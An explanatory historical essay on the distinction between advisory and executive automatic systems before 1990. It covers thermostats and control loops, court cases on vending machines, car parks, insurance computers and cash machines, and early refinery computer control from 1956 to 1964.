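# Advisory and executive control in early AI and automated systems before 1990

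## What separates a machine that advises from one that acts

Automatic systems take part in decisions in two ways. An *advisory system* gives a person a message, and nothing happens until that person acts. An *executive system* carries out the action itself, such as moving a valve, a rudder or a signal, or releasing goods. A wall thermometer with a red mark at 20 °C is a simple advisory system, because someone has to see that the room is cold and turn up the heater. A thermostat is an executive system, because it switches the heater on without anyone's help.

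Machines that advise and machines that act are both much older than the computer, and the word *automation* covers both. In *Automation*, the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan used it for everything that machines do for people faster, more accurately or more efficiently than people could do it directly. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, defines it more narrowly as a device or system that does, in part or in full, what a human operator used to do. By that definition, a car's electric starter motor counted as automation while drivers still used a crank, but is now just another part of the car. Neither definition depends on whether the output goes to a person or to a motor. Some specialists, the National Research Council noted, keep *automation* for functions in which the operator cannot intervene, and call the rest *computer assistance*.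 This distinction differs from the one between advising and acting. A thermostat with an off switch would count as assistance, although it runs the heater without anyone's approval.

### The steps of a decision

Keeping a room warm takes five steps. Someone or something must measure the temperature, interpret the reading (is the room too cold?), choose what to do, do it, and check whether it worked. Engineers divide this sequence in slightly different ways. The US Department of Energy's *Process Controls*, a training handbook for nuclear facilities, lists four functions: measurement, comparison, computation and correction. It doesn't list checking separately because the next measurement serves as the check. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) also listed four: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. They intended the division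 to help designers decide how far to automate each function.

A person can take over from the machine at any point in this chain. With a plain thermometer, the machine measures and the person does everything else. If a lamp lights up when the room is too cold, the machine also interprets the measurement. If a display instead reads "turn the heater to 3", the machine also chooses the action. All three devices are advisory because a person still has to turn the knob. A device becomes executive only when it carries out the action itself, so a designer can automate every earlier step and the device will still be advisory.

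Whether a machine advises or acts does not depend on how sophisticated it is. *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA study by Wiener and Curry (1980), imagined an onboard system that would weigh the cost of flying around bad weather against the discomfort of flying through it, and would then navigate along the best course and altitude. The study added that readers who disliked the idea could replace "navigate over" with "recommend to the crew". Both versions use the same sensors and arithmetic, and differ only in whether the result goes to the aircraft's controls or to the crew.

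A machine can also check a person's work. Wiener and Curry treated automating control and automating monitoring as independent. The person monitors the machine when control is automated, and is monitored by it when monitoring is automated. Someone who runs a heater by hand, with an alarm that rings at 28 °C, has automated the monitoring but not the control.

### The control loop

Checking leads back to measuring, so the steps form a circle, which engineers call a *control loop*. *Feedback* is the information that travels from the result back to the next choice. Otto Mayr's history *The Origins of Feedback Control* (1970) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who described feedback as controlling a system by "reinserting into it the results of its past performance". The word came from radio pioneers around 1900, but feedback devices go back more than two thousand years.

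A loop needs something to aim at. This is the *set point*, the desired value of whatever the controller is supposed to hold steady, as Energy, Mines and Resources Canada's *Automatic Controls* (1987) defines it. Suppose the occupants of a room set their thermostat to 20 °C. The commonest kind of thermostat then follows a rule like this one, where *T* is the measured temperature:

- if *T* is below 19.5 °C, switch the heater on;
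- if *T* is above 20.5 °C, switch it off;
- otherwise leave it as it is.

This is two-position control. The one-degree band in the middle, called the differential gap, keeps the heater from switching on and off every few seconds. The Canadian manual describes the same arrangement for a water tank, with a pump that starts when the tank is 50.5 per cent full and stops at 49.5 per cent. A wider gap means fewer starts and larger swings. The level also overshoots both limits a little. A room's temperature does the same, because a radiator stays hot for a while after the burner goes out.

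A person can run the same loop. The manual describes a stream of hot water mixing with a stream of cold, first under manual control and then under automatic control. In the first case, an operator reads a temperature gauge and adjusts the hot-water valve with the set point in mind. In the second, a controller compares the measurement with the set point and moves the valve. The physics and the feedback loop are the same, except that the manual loop passes through the operator's eyes and hands. According to the manual, operators can respond late because the effect of a disturbance takes time to show, then overcorrect, and their attention can slip at shift changes. The manual was written to encourage automatic control, so it is a better guide to the weaknesses of operators than to those of controllers. The Department of Energy handbook partly makes up for this by requiring that an operator be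 able to take over by hand if the control system fails.

Usage differs on what to call a control loop that includes a person. A Taylor & Francis passage on industrial control calls the loop "open" when the system shows an error light and an operator responds by turning a valve. But the operator's action depends on the measurement, and the next measurement depends on that action, so it makes more sense to call the loop closed through a person. A heater on a timer that runs from six to seven every morning, whatever the season, is open-loop because its action doesn't depend on a measurement, and executive because it acts rather than advises.

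Most real arrangements mix the two roles. In *supervisory control*, a person sets goals and monitors a computer that controls the process from moment to moment. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, described the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the experience. Someone using a thermostat does this on a small scale when they set it to 20 °C, notice the heater running with the windows open, switch it off, and perhaps choose 19 °C the next week. In a larger installation, the supervisor sees and acts only through the computer. Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out that the supervisor may then not know whether the computer is correcting itself against fresh measurements or just following a fixed list of instructions.

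### Two early heaters

In heating, machines acted before they gave advice. In the early 17th century the Dutch engineer Cornelis Drebbel, who worked in England, built a furnace that regulated its own temperature. As Mayr explained, warmth expanded alcohol in a sealed glass vessel, the alcohol pushed up a column of mercury, and the mercury lifted a rod that closed a damper and choked the fire. When the furnace cooled, the mercury sank and the damper opened again. Drebbel wanted a constant temperature for turning base metals into gold, and he also used the device to incubate eggs. According to Bissell in *A History of Automatic Control*, the device had screws for adjusting the set point.

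More than two centuries later, Warren Johnson, a professor at the State Normal School in Whitewater, Wisconsin, had a janitor who interrupted class about once an hour to read the thermometer before going down to the basement to adjust the furnace dampers. In 1883 Johnson patented an "electric tele-thermoscope" to solve the problem. The WSJ Society's *W. S. Johnson First Patented Invention* says that a thermostat in each room closed a circuit that rang a bell in the basement and showed "warm" or "cold" for that room, and the janitor then shifted the damper. Johnson Controls' *Our Founder* says instead that the circuit itself controlled the damper. Johnson's patent, as quoted in ControlTrends' *Warren S. Johnson Patented the Thermostat in 1883*, supports the first account, since it concerns "devices adapted to indicate, at any convenient point, the relative temperature in rooms". The confusion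 is easy to understand, because a closing contact can ring a bell or start a motor equally well. On the better evidence, though, this ancestor of the modern thermostat was an adviser, unlike Drebbel's far older furnace.

### Four questions to ask of any system

Whether a system advises or acts is the main thing to know about it, but some systems that act are harmless and some are very hard to stop. Four questions bring out the differences:

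1. Is the output a message or a command?
2. What happens if nobody does anything?
3. Can a person stop it in time?
4. How many different outcomes may it choose between?

A machine's output is a message if the wire carrying it ends at a lamp, a bell or a screen, and a command if the wire ends at a relay or a motor. Grammar makes no difference, so a display that reads "TURN HEATER ON" is still a message.

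A system that advises and one that acts can look the same until nobody responds. When Johnson's janitor ignored the bell, the damper stayed where it was and the classroom kept getting colder. A thermostat turns on the heater even if the occupants of the room ignore it. Between these are systems that involve a person without depending on one. Wiener and Curry asked whether an automatic system should make a change and inform the operator, or make the change only after the operator acknowledges it. Another design announces a change and goes ahead unless someone objects within a set time, which is one level above asking for approval on Sheridan and William Verplank's ten-level scale of automation. Suppose a heating controller displays "new schedule: 17 °C overnight" with two buttons, *accept* and *cancel*. With the same screen, an empty house could keep its old schedule because the controller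 waits for *accept*, or get the new one because the controller starts it after ten minutes unless someone presses *cancel*.

To stop a machine, a person has to notice what is happening, understand it and reach the switch before the effect becomes irreversible. The time available for this is the *time to intervene*. Sheridan and Hennessy gave the example of an elevator operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses "door open" to reverse the doors, which close automatically but slowly enough for someone to stop them. A room heater allows many minutes. At the other extreme, they cited the emergency systems of nuclear power plants, where an electronic trigger inserts the control rods or injects coolant when conditions become extremely abnormal, and the operators take the follow-up actions. Designers can also remove the switch. The National Research Council reported a distinction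 between *autonomy*, the ability to carry out many operations after a person has started the machine, and *authority*, the power to do things that the operator cannot override. An ordinary thermostat has autonomy, and one that a landlord has locked in a box also has authority over the tenants.

Systems also differ in *discretion*, the range of outcomes they may choose between without asking anyone. "Choose" is a loaded word to use of a thermostat. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, held that it is sometimes correct to speak of a machine's beliefs, intentions and wants, if one does so conservatively. Discretion requires only that more than one output was possible and that the machine's own working determined which one occurred. A thermostat has two outputs, on and off, and anyone who knows the set point and the temperature can usually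 predict which will occur. The number of outcomes is a crude measure of discretion, which is wide when the outcomes differ in kind. Energy, Mines and Resources Canada also described modulating control, in which a valve can take any position within its range, but the infinitely many outputs this allows differ only in the amount of hot water.

The heater is an example of how much the answers can differ. The table adds a program that diagnoses faults in the heating and recommends a repair.

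| Arrangement | Output | If nobody does anything | Time to intervene | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell and janitor | Message | The damper stays where it is | No limit: the janitor has to act first | "Warm" or "cold" |
| Thermostat | Command | The heater goes on or off | Many minutes | On or off |
| Schedule with a veto | Notice, then command | The new schedule starts | Ten minutes, then until the house cools | Many schedules |
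| Fault-finding program | Message | The fault remains | No limit: a repairer has to act first | Dozens of different repairs |

The thermostat acts entirely on its own but has almost nothing to choose between. The fault-finding program may choose among remedies as different as bleeding a radiator and replacing the boiler, but a person has to carry them out. Someone worried about machines making decisions might reasonably worry about the thermostat's independence or the program's range of choices.

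### Expert systems

In the 1980s, a fault-finding program of this sort would probably have been an *expert system*, a program that reasons from a specialist's knowledge, usually written as if-then rules. A programmer might interview a heating engineer and write down rules such as "if the burner is lit and the radiators are cold, then the pump has probably failed". These rules form the knowledge base, and a separate part of the program, the inference engine, applies them to the facts of a case. It can work forwards from the facts to a conclusion, or backwards from a suspected fault, asking the user for facts that would confirm it. Because the rules are separate from the inference engine, the engineer can correct a rule without rewriting the program, and the program can display the rules behind a conclusion for the user to judge. But the program is limited to what someone has put into the rules,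 and a fault the engineer never mentioned may lead to a wrong answer or none. An expert system can be used either to advise or to act. The same rule about the pump can produce a line of text for a repairer or a signal that starts the spare pump. Sheridan and Hennessy listed the computer's ability to serve as an expert aid to operators alongside its ability to control automatically.

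## Vending machines, cash machines and whose act a sale is

A coin-operated vending machine is among the simplest executive systems. A customer inserts a coin, and the machine tests it and either releases the goods or doesn't. The owner may be miles away. Nobody on the seller's side sees the customer, agrees to the sale or hands over the goods, yet the customer now owns them. In the 19th century, long before data-protection law covered automated decisions, courts began to work out whose act such a sale was.

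### How a coin opens a latch

The coin test checks physical properties that are hard to imitate all at once. The slot keeps out a coin that is too wide or too thick, and a gap further down drops one that is too small into the reject tray. A counterweighted cradle tips only under enough weight. A magnet catches iron and steel. It also induces small electric currents in a copper-alloy coin rolling past, which slow the coin by an amount that depends on the metal. A genuine coin therefore leaves the magnet at a known speed and lands in the right channel, while a lead blank rolls too fast and misses it.

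An accepted coin releases the latch that blocks a drawer, knob or slide. In many older machines the coin did nothing else, and the customer pushed or pulled to get the goods out. The latch then dropped back, ready for the next coin.

Hero of Alexandria, a Greek writer on mechanics, wrote the earliest known description of such a machine. History of Information's *Hero of Alexandria, Pneumatica, Venice, Gr. 516* calls it the first automatic vending machine. A worshipper dropped a coin through a slot, and a set amount of holy water flowed out. An eclipse that Hero mentioned puts him in the first century, but the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Hero Of Alexandria* (2008) says scholars have proposed dates from 150 BC to AD 250. Hero may not have invented the dispenser. The Hopkin Thomas Project's *Editor's Preface*, written for an English translation of 1851, says he claimed to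 have added his own discoveries to those of earlier writers but never said which were his.

Inside the chest, a lever turned on an upright rod. One end widened into a plate beneath the slot, and from the other end hung a lid that closed the water pipe. The lid had to be heavier than the empty plate, but lighter than the plate with a coin on it. If the two arms of the lever are equal, and *P*, *L* and *C* are the weights of the plate, the lid and the coin, then the condition is

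*P* < *L* < *P* + *C*.

In Hero's machine, the lid was heavier than the empty plate, so it kept the pipe shut. A coin made the plate heavier than the lid, which opened the pipe. Once the coin slid off the tilting plate, the lid fell back and the water stopped. The machine responded only to weight. If the plate weighed 50 grams and the lid 60, anything heavier than 10 grams would open the pipe, including a pebble.

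Later machines tested more, but people still got worthless metal past them. *Defrauding a Robot Circa 1887* (Grimmelmann, 2015) reproduces the English case of *R v Hands*, about an "automatic box" that gave a cigarette to anyone who put in a penny and pushed a knob. The defendants had used a worthless piece of metal that had the same effect as a penny. The machine worked as its maker intended, but Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, had no doubt that taking the cigarette was larceny, because the means of getting it out were fraudulent. On this view, an owner who sets a machine to release goods for anything shaped like a penny has not agreed to part with them for every such object.

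However elaborate the test, the machine can only release the goods or refuse. It can't negotiate the price or give credit, and anyone who knows the coin can predict the result, whether or not following such a fixed rule counts as deciding. Unlike a thermostat, a basic vending machine doesn't check the effect of its action, so it can keep the coin and deliver nothing. In May 1895, according to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, an MP named Weir asked the government to require a fitting that would stop penny-in-the-slot machines from taking coins when out of order. James Bryce, the President of the Board of Trade, replied that neither his department nor the Home Office had the power to do so.

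### Cigarettes on a Sunday

In *Spence v. Ravenscroft* (1914), a High Court of Australia case, judges disagreed about whether a vending machine's owner makes the sale when the machine works and the coin is good. Lionel Ravenscroft paid a steamship company £60 a year to keep his slot machines on seven of its steamers. On Sunday 19 October 1913, a police constable boarded one of the steamers in Sydney harbour, put threepence in a machine, pulled the slide and received a packet of cigarettes. New South Wales banned Sunday trading, with a penalty of up to £3.

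The magistrate dismissed the charge because, in his view, an inanimate thing could not be Ravenscroft's agent and no person had performed any service. The High Court upheld the dismissal by three judges to one, but for a narrower reason. The majority read the law as aimed at personal conduct, so there was no offence without some human labour or attention on the Sunday itself.

Isaacs, the dissenting judge, thought the magistrate had the point backwards. A person who commits an offence through a child, an unsuspecting helper or a trained animal is the real offender, because the law treats the intermediary as that person's instrument. A slot machine is plainly an instrument, so the sale was Ravenscroft's own act. Isaacs also pointed out that, under the majority's test, selling the last cigarette loaded on Saturday at ten on Sunday morning would not be trading, but if the owner refilled the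 machine at half past ten and went away, a sale at six that evening would be.

The majority held only that Ravenscroft had done nothing on the Sunday, not that the machine had done the selling. Ferguson, the judge in the court below, had also found for Ravenscroft, but he accepted that as a matter of contract the sales were "trading by him". The goods were on offer from the moment they went into the machine, and each buyer accepted the offer by paying.

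### The ticket that came too late

More than fifty years later Lord Denning used the same idea in *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (1970), a case in the Court of Appeal of England and Wales. In 1964 Francis Thornton drove to a new automatic car park in London. A notice outside gave the charges and said that cars were parked at their owners' risk. There was no attendant. As Thornton drove up, a red light turned green and a machine pushed out a ticket. Its small print referred to conditions displayed on the premises, which were on a pillar inside. One of them, deep in a long clause, excluded the company's liability for injuring its customers. Three hours later Thornton paid at the office, went to put his things in the boot, and was badly hurt in an accident. The trial judge found him and the company equally to blame and awarded him a little over £3,637. The company appealed, relying on the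 conditions the ticket referred to.

In older cases about railway tickets, the courts treated the ticket as the company's offer, which the passenger accepted by keeping it. Denning called this a fiction even for railways, since hardly anyone read the conditions, but a passenger could in theory hand the ticket back to the clerk. A customer at a machine "may protest to the machine, even swear at it", but nothing will change. Denning therefore placed the offer earlier. The owner makes it by holding the machine out as ready to take money, on the terms of any notice placed on or near it. The customer accepts by putting the money in, so any terms the ticket adds come too late to be part of the contract.

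Only Denning adopted this analysis, as Lord Justice Megaw and Sir Gordon Willmer declined to say exactly when the parties had made their contract. It also fits the facts a little awkwardly. Thornton put no money into any machine, so Denning had to find the acceptance in the movement of the car, which turned the light green. He also held that the company would lose even if the machine were "a booking clerk in disguise", because the company had not done enough to draw attention to such a drastic condition. The other two judges agreed that the notice was inadequate.

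They also agreed that Thornton had had no real chance to withdraw. Megaw pictured drivers leaving their cars in the entrance, one after another, to go and look for the conditions. Willmer distinguished the case because a person had handed over the ticket in every earlier one, whereas there was "something quite irrevocable" about a machine. A customer who has no time to intervene needs to know the terms beforehand, and the judges left it to the machine's owner to make them known.

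### A computer reinstates a policy

The car park machine did what its owner wanted, but the insurance company in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, 1972) regretted what its computer had done.

Alfred Bockhorst's car insurance lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid the premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on Saturday 4 October he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium to Richard Dame, State Farm's local agent in Stafford, Kansas, then went to see Dame and told him about the accident. Dame collected the letter at about 1 p.m. and sent the cheque on to the regional office in Missouri, without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment.

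By Monday 6 October the local claims adjuster and the claims superintendent knew the facts and doubted that the policy covered Bockhorst. The superintendent told the head of the division that handled the cheque about this doubt. But the computer had no information about the accident or the time of payment and automatically issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, 44 minutes before the accident. State Farm posted the reinstated policy on 10 October, and didn't tell Bockhorst until 18 November that it would not cover him.

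The deciding issue was waiver, which under Kansas law means intentionally giving up a right with full knowledge of the facts. State Farm argued that it had not intended to waive anything. It said that an "unyielding and unimaginative" computer had produced the notice, and that the staff who handled the payment had learned of the accident too late to take the payment out of the machine.

The court rejected this argument on two grounds. First, several employees had known all the facts before the notice went out, and one part of a company is responsible for what another part knows. Second, the reinstatement was avoidable. "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," wrote Judge Murrah. State Farm conceded that the payment would never have been entered into the computer if Dame had mentioned the accident, and that the policy would have restarted at the correct hour if he had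 given the time.

The ruling rests at least as much on what the staff did as on Murrah's line. They learned the facts four days before they posted the policy, and nobody wrote to Bockhorst until more than five weeks after it was posted. The court didn't need to answer the harder question of whether State Farm would have lost if nobody there had known of the accident.

### Cash from a closed account

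Cash machines brought the same problem to banks. In *Judd v. Citibank* (1980), where a customer disputed $800 of withdrawals, a New York court observed that the transaction needs no bank teller. The machine tests a card roughly as a vending machine tests a coin. It can also look up the account when it is connected to the bank's main computer, but when it is off-line it may have to rely on only the card and the customer's secret number.

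In *Kennison v Daire* (1986), the High Court of Australia considered the larceny conviction of Kennison, who had closed his bank account but kept his card. He used the card to take $200 from a cash machine while it was off-line. The bank had programmed the machine, when off-line, to pay up to $200 to anyone with a card and the matching number.

Larceny is taking property without the owner's consent, whereas in fraud a deceived owner hands it over willingly. *Taking Possession* (Steel, 2008) draws this distinction by whether possession passes with consent. Kennison therefore argued that the bank had consented. On his argument, the bank wanted the machine to follow its program, and the program instructed the machine to pay, so the bank intended the payment.

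The High Court disagreed and upheld the conviction. The bank had agreed to pay only people with current accounts, and setting up its machine in a way that made cheating easy did not amount to agreeing to the cheating. No employee with authority had approved this withdrawal, and the machine could not approve it on the bank's behalf. Mondaq's *My ATM overpays can I keep it*, a commentary for the general public, adds that a machine without a mind can't be fooled either, which left theft as the only possible crime. According to a summary of the English case *Davies v Flackett* (1973), nobody can deceive a machine because it has no mind, though it is doubtful whether this holds under the Theft Acts.

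### Are the rulings consistent?

| Dispute | What the machine did | What the court had to settle | Where the court looked for the owner's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thornton's injury | Turned a light green and issued a ticket | Whether the driver was bound by a condition | The notices the company gave, and when |
| Bockhorst's policy | Issued a notice of reinstatement | Whether the insurer had waived its right to refuse | What its staff knew and failed to do |
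| Kennison's withdrawal | Paid out $200 | Whether the bank had agreed to part with the money | The bank's arrangement with its account holders |

The car park company and the insurer were bound by what their machines had done, but the bank was not. The courts were applying the law of England, Kansas and Australia, so none had to follow the others. Still, it seems odd that a machine can bind its owner to a contract but can't consent to a withdrawal.

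Most of the conflict disappears because each court looked for the owner's decision in something people had done, before or while the machine acted, and none found it in the machine itself. The customer's honesty also mattered. Bockhorst told Dame about the accident straight away, and the Tenth Circuit distinguished his case from earlier ones in which customers had hidden a loss and the insurance was void from the start. If Bockhorst had kept quiet, his case would have been much closer to Kennison's.

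The bank's records presumably showed that Kennison's account was closed. If a company is held to know whatever any part of it knows, then the bank, like State Farm, paid with full knowledge. It had arguably taken its risk more deliberately than State Farm, by choosing to let the machine pay out while it was cut off from the records. The best reply to this objection is that waiver and larceny law have different purposes. Waiver can hold a company to a step that it later regrets, whereas larceny depends on whether the owner really agreed to the taking, and Kennison had no reason to think that the bank had agreed.

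That reply supports the result in *Kennison*, but not the broad statement that a machine cannot consent for its owner. When a customer with money in the account uses the same machine, the bank plainly does consent. It consented in advance by setting up the machine and issuing the card, much as Ravenscroft offered his cigarettes for sale by stocking the slot machine. The machine carries out a consent the owner has already given, and the owner may have consented to fewer transactions than the program allows.

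Alex Steel argued in the Criminal Law Journal (2011) that prosecutors can treat an unauthorised withdrawal from a cash machine as both theft and fraud, while similar behaviour with a human teller is generally not a crime. Steel called the result "deeply flawed and contradictory". If Steel's account of the law is right, replacing the teller with a machine can make a criminal of a customer who takes advantage of the bank's mistake, even though the bank loses the same amount.

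Because a machine has no mind that can be deceived, New South Wales defines deception by statute to include causing a computer or other machine to respond in a way that the person is not authorised to bring about. Someone still has to determine what the owner authorised. The Australian practice Stacks Law Firm describes a customer who was sentenced to four and a half years under this provision and spent five months in prison before an appeal court quashed the convictions in 2016. The bank's terms had provided for overdrawing the account. In Ireland, the Irish Examiner's *Case over ATM withdrawals dismissed* reports on a man who withdrew €13,600 in 2012, during a computer fault that let Ulster Bank's customers take out unlimited cash. The judge dismissed the case because the prosecution, which had also failed to prove that the bank existed, had not proved that the bank didn't consent.

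## Refinery and chemical plant computers, 1956 to 1964

Refineries in the 1950s had operators in their control rooms day and night. Engineers who brought computers into refineries and chemical plants could therefore send a computer's results either to an operator or straight to the equipment. Between 1956 and 1964 they tried both, and some built systems that could switch between the two.

Much of the work was already automatic. Each important temperature, pressure and flow had its own analogue controller, often worked by compressed air, which held it at a value the operator chose (the set point), as a thermostat holds a room at 20 °C. But a plant's profit depended on quantities that no gauge showed, such as the yield, or the rate at which the process used up its catalyst (the material that speeds up a reaction). Freilich (1959), an engineer at the computer maker Burroughs, called these the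 secondary variables in *Process Computer Control*, and the temperatures, pressures and flows the primary ones. Operators could not calculate the secondary variables in time to act on them, so they ran the plant almost entirely by the primary ones.

From 1954 plants began to install data loggers, which converted instrument readings into compact digital records. Freilich judged that loggers seldom paid for themselves in a working unit, because they did nothing to change how much it produced. A computer could do more, and engineers distinguished four ways of using one:

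| Arrangement | Who or what chooses the set points | What holds the plant to them | If the computer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-line calculation | The operator, using figures worked out earlier | Analogue controllers | The operator carries on with the old figures |
| On-line operating guides | The operator, using current figures | Analogue controllers | The operator goes back to running the plant by its gauges |
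| Automatic resetting | The computer | Analogue controllers | The set points stay where the computer last put them |
| Direct digital control | The operator or another computer | The computer | Every loop can fail at once, unless there is a back-up |

An inner control loop holds a temperature at its set point, and an outer loop determines that set point. The computer takes over the outer loop from the operator in automatic resetting, and the inner loop from the instruments in direct digital control.

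### Operating guides

An *operating guide* is a figure that a plant computer calculates and shows to the operator, who then adjusts the controls. In the off-line version, someone copied readings from charts and log sheets, punched them into cards or tape and took them to a computer that had no connection to the plant. The guides were out of date by the time they came back. Phister (1959), in *How To Plan Computer Control*, pointed out that the best settings depend on things the operator can't control, such as the raw material, the weather and the condition of the equipment, and that these often change several times a day and sometimes every minute. The computer could instead print a table covering every likely combination, but the table would usually be too cumbersome to use, since four changing conditions with ten levels each would require 10,000 rows.

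In an on-line trial early in 1956, engineers from Du Pont and Burroughs linked a chemical process at Niagara Falls, New York, by telephone line to a general-purpose computer in Philadelphia. The line carried about ten measurements, from which the computer calculated the yield, the production rate and the losses of material. As far as Freilich knew, no digital computer had worked in real time with a chemical process before. The link was a temporary test of whether a plant could be run with such figures. Freilich reported no improvement in yield from it.

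In August 1956 engineers used a similar method to test a new boiler at the West Penn Power Company, near Pittsburgh. A logger measured the boiler during start-up, and a teletype sent the readings to a Burroughs computer in New York. Within an hour, the computer returned figures such as the boiler's efficiency. The engineers ran 322 tests in less than a month. According to Freilich, the tests showed that ordinary commercial instruments were accurate enough to reveal changes in the secondary variables.

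With on-line guides, an operator could see a heat exchanger fouling or a catalyst losing strength and compensate as it happened. Freilich hoped this would keep yields consistently high, rather than middling on average over a long period. He also thought the arrangement was safe, because the computer reached the controllers only through the operator. If the computer failed, the plant would not shut down, and the process would be no worse off than without a computer. The operator could also handle unusual situations, so programmers didn't need to write special programs for them.

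Freilich nevertheless told prospective buyers to ask whether the plant could make all the necessary measurements, particularly of product quality, and whether spending the same money on better process equipment would do more good.

Computers that only advised operators stayed in use after other plants had switched to automatic resetting. A newspaper-style photograph caption in the online archive Calisphere (1962) describes an IBM system at Standard Oil of California's El Segundo plant, which broke heavy oil into lighter products. The system scanned about 40 readings a minute, detected changes and gave the operator the information needed to act on them. According to the caption, the system increased the value of the plant's products, so an advisory computer could apparently justify its cost.

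### Letting the computer move the set points

In automatic resetting, which Freilich called automatic optimisation, the computer signals a motor or similar device to move each controller's set point. *Industrial Process Control (1963)* compares the computer to a foreman who watches the results and orders changes, while conventional controllers continue to regulate each variable.

To choose the settings, the computer needs a measure of what is best. Phister's engineers began with a simple equation:

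profit = value of products − cost of raw materials − operating costs.

They left out fixed costs such as insurance, which don't depend on how anyone runs the process. They then added limits, such as a maximum reactor pressure, and equations for how each setting affected the product. The computer measured the conditions it couldn't control, put them into the equations and solved for the set points that gave the highest profit within the limits. For example, if raising a reactor's temperature by five degrees produces an extra $40 of product an hour but costs $25 in fuel and $10 in catalyst, the change is worth $5 an hour. If a poorer raw material arrives and the extra product is worth only $30, the same change loses $5 an hour, and the computer should turn the temperature back down.

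Phister's main argument for automatic resetting was that an operator might miss that the balance had shifted. Phister argued that even approximate equations, applied all the time, would do better than an operator making occasional adjustments from a "limited, qualitative understanding" of the process. This is plausible for a plant whose conditions change every few minutes, but much less so for one that changes twice a day, where an operator with on-line guides would have time to make the same adjustment. Phister was director of engineering at Thompson Ramo Wooldridge, which sold computers for automatic resetting.

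Freilich described a method that needed no equations. The computer could change a setting slightly, check whether the result improved, and repeat until no further change helped. Westinghouse sold a controller called OPCON that worked this way, and Dow Chemical had tried it on a chemical process. But many processes took hours to respond to a change, and the raw material might have changed by then, so the computer could wrongly attribute a result to its own adjustment. With many variables, the search would also be extremely slow. Delay caused problems for control with equations too, because a computer that keeps correcting before its last correction has taken effect can make a process swing instead of settling.

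Freilich's solution to computer failure was a "fail safe" link that left the process at its last settings. The analogue controllers would keep those settings, and the operator could take over changing them. Phister wanted devices that would similarly hold the set points if the computer suddenly lost its connection, and that would switch the computer off automatically under specified abnormal conditions.

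Holding the last settings works well for a while because the inner loops are still running. If the feed turns cold, a controller with a frozen set point still opens the steam valve to keep the temperature up. But the settings suit the conditions at the moment of failure, and they go out of date just as off-line guides do. Freezing them also doesn't help if the computer keeps running and sends out wrong numbers. Phister recognised this danger and asked engineers to plan for the failure of a single resistor as well as for a loss of power. Someone also had to be able to take over. Phister expected operators to do so only every couple of months or so, and therefore wanted companies to keep them in training, whereas operators who worked from guides got that practice every day.

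The change from advising to acting could be small. Freilich noted that some of the on-line guide installations could already position set points automatically, and would do so once engineers had the necessary operating data and enough confidence in the system. Plant staff could thus compare the computer's advice with the operators' judgement before giving it control, much as the expert system YES/MVS later took over a computer operator's work one command at a time in the 1980s.

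### Port Arthur

In March 1959, the Texaco refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, began using an RW-300 computer to adjust set points on a unit that joined light gases into heavier molecules for petrol. The unit handled 1,600 barrels a day, according to the trade editor Lee Nichols. Bennett (2002), in *Control and the Digital Computer*, calls the installation the first industrial control system based on a digital computer. The computer received 103 measurements and had 14 outputs. Nine of these adjusted the set points of analogue controllers, and the other five worked the reactor's feed valves directly. Nichols calls the installation direct digital control, but that term fits only the five outputs that worked valves.

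The RW-300 began as a military design. The textbook *Measurement and Control Basics* explains that Ramo-Wooldridge had lost a US Air Force contract to Hughes Aircraft, whose computer flew an aeroplane in 1954 by changing the autopilot's set points. Ramo-Wooldridge then repackaged its design for industry. According to the textbook, electronics companies looking for new customers did more to start computer control than the plants did.

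Texaco and Ramo-Wooldridge had begun work in 1956, almost three years before the computer went on-line. Phister's article, published two months before that date, describes how Ramo-Wooldridge prepared plants for closed-loop control. Engineers first spent two weeks to a month choosing a process that might repay the $200,000 to $300,000 cost of a system. As a rule of thumb, the expected improvement had to bring in half the system's cost each year. A $250,000 system that promised a 5 per cent improvement would need a process that added at least $2.5 million a year to the value of its raw materials.

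A team of two to six engineers then studied the process for four to eight months. They tested their equations on a week to a month of past operating data and calculated what the computer would have done in place of the operators, which let them evaluate its decisions without changing the plant's operation. The results needed some caution because the same equations were used to choose the computer's settings and to estimate the resulting yield. If the equations overestimated the yield at a high temperature, the computer would choose that temperature and the study would overstate the benefit. Phister's plan partly guarded against this by first comparing the equations' predictions with the plant's actual yields, and by checking in a final stage, after installation, whether the promised gains had appeared.

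The Computer History Museum's *Computers in Control* credits the Port Arthur computer with higher operating efficiency and lower catalyst replacement costs, but gives no figures. Even with figures, it would be hard to separate the benefit of calculating better settings from the benefit of applying them automatically. Operators applying the same settings by hand might have achieved much of the improvement.

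### Sun Oil's objection

Sun Oil doubted that most plants needed a complex on-line computer. As Freilich reported, the company divided the problem into three steps: measure the important variables, find the equations for the most economical operation, and find a means of keeping the plant running that way. Only the third step could require an on-line computer, and even there an extremely simple mechanism might be enough once engineers knew the best way to run the process.

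Sun Oil therefore planned to use computers mainly as experimental equipment. It chose a full-size distillation column that separated two forms of butane at about 200 barrels an hour, and fitted it with extra instruments. Engineers would first run the column under varied conditions to learn how it behaved, then connect one computer to its set points, and later try an OPCON. Once they found the best kind of control, they would install the simplest permanent device that could provide it and move the computer to another process. If the column needed only operating guides, a fairly simple calculator could supply them.

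This was an objection to paying for flexibility that a plant would rarely use, and it applied to advisory and executive computers alike. The simple permanent device might well act on its own, but with less discretion than the computer it replaced, since it would follow one rule that engineers had already tested. The plan's weakness is that a process can change after the experiment ends. A fixed device would then keep applying the old rule, while engineers could give a computer new equations.

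*We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM? (2011)* gives some support to Sun Oil's doubts with a recollection of a slightly later machine, an IBM 1800 that changed the set points in a mill. The writer remembers being "a bit spooked" on first seeing the controller knobs turn by themselves. The computer's optimising routines worked, but operators often ran the processes by hand, and it eventually did little more than gather data. One person's memory can't show how common this was, but it suggests that a system designed for executive control could spend much of its life as a data logger.

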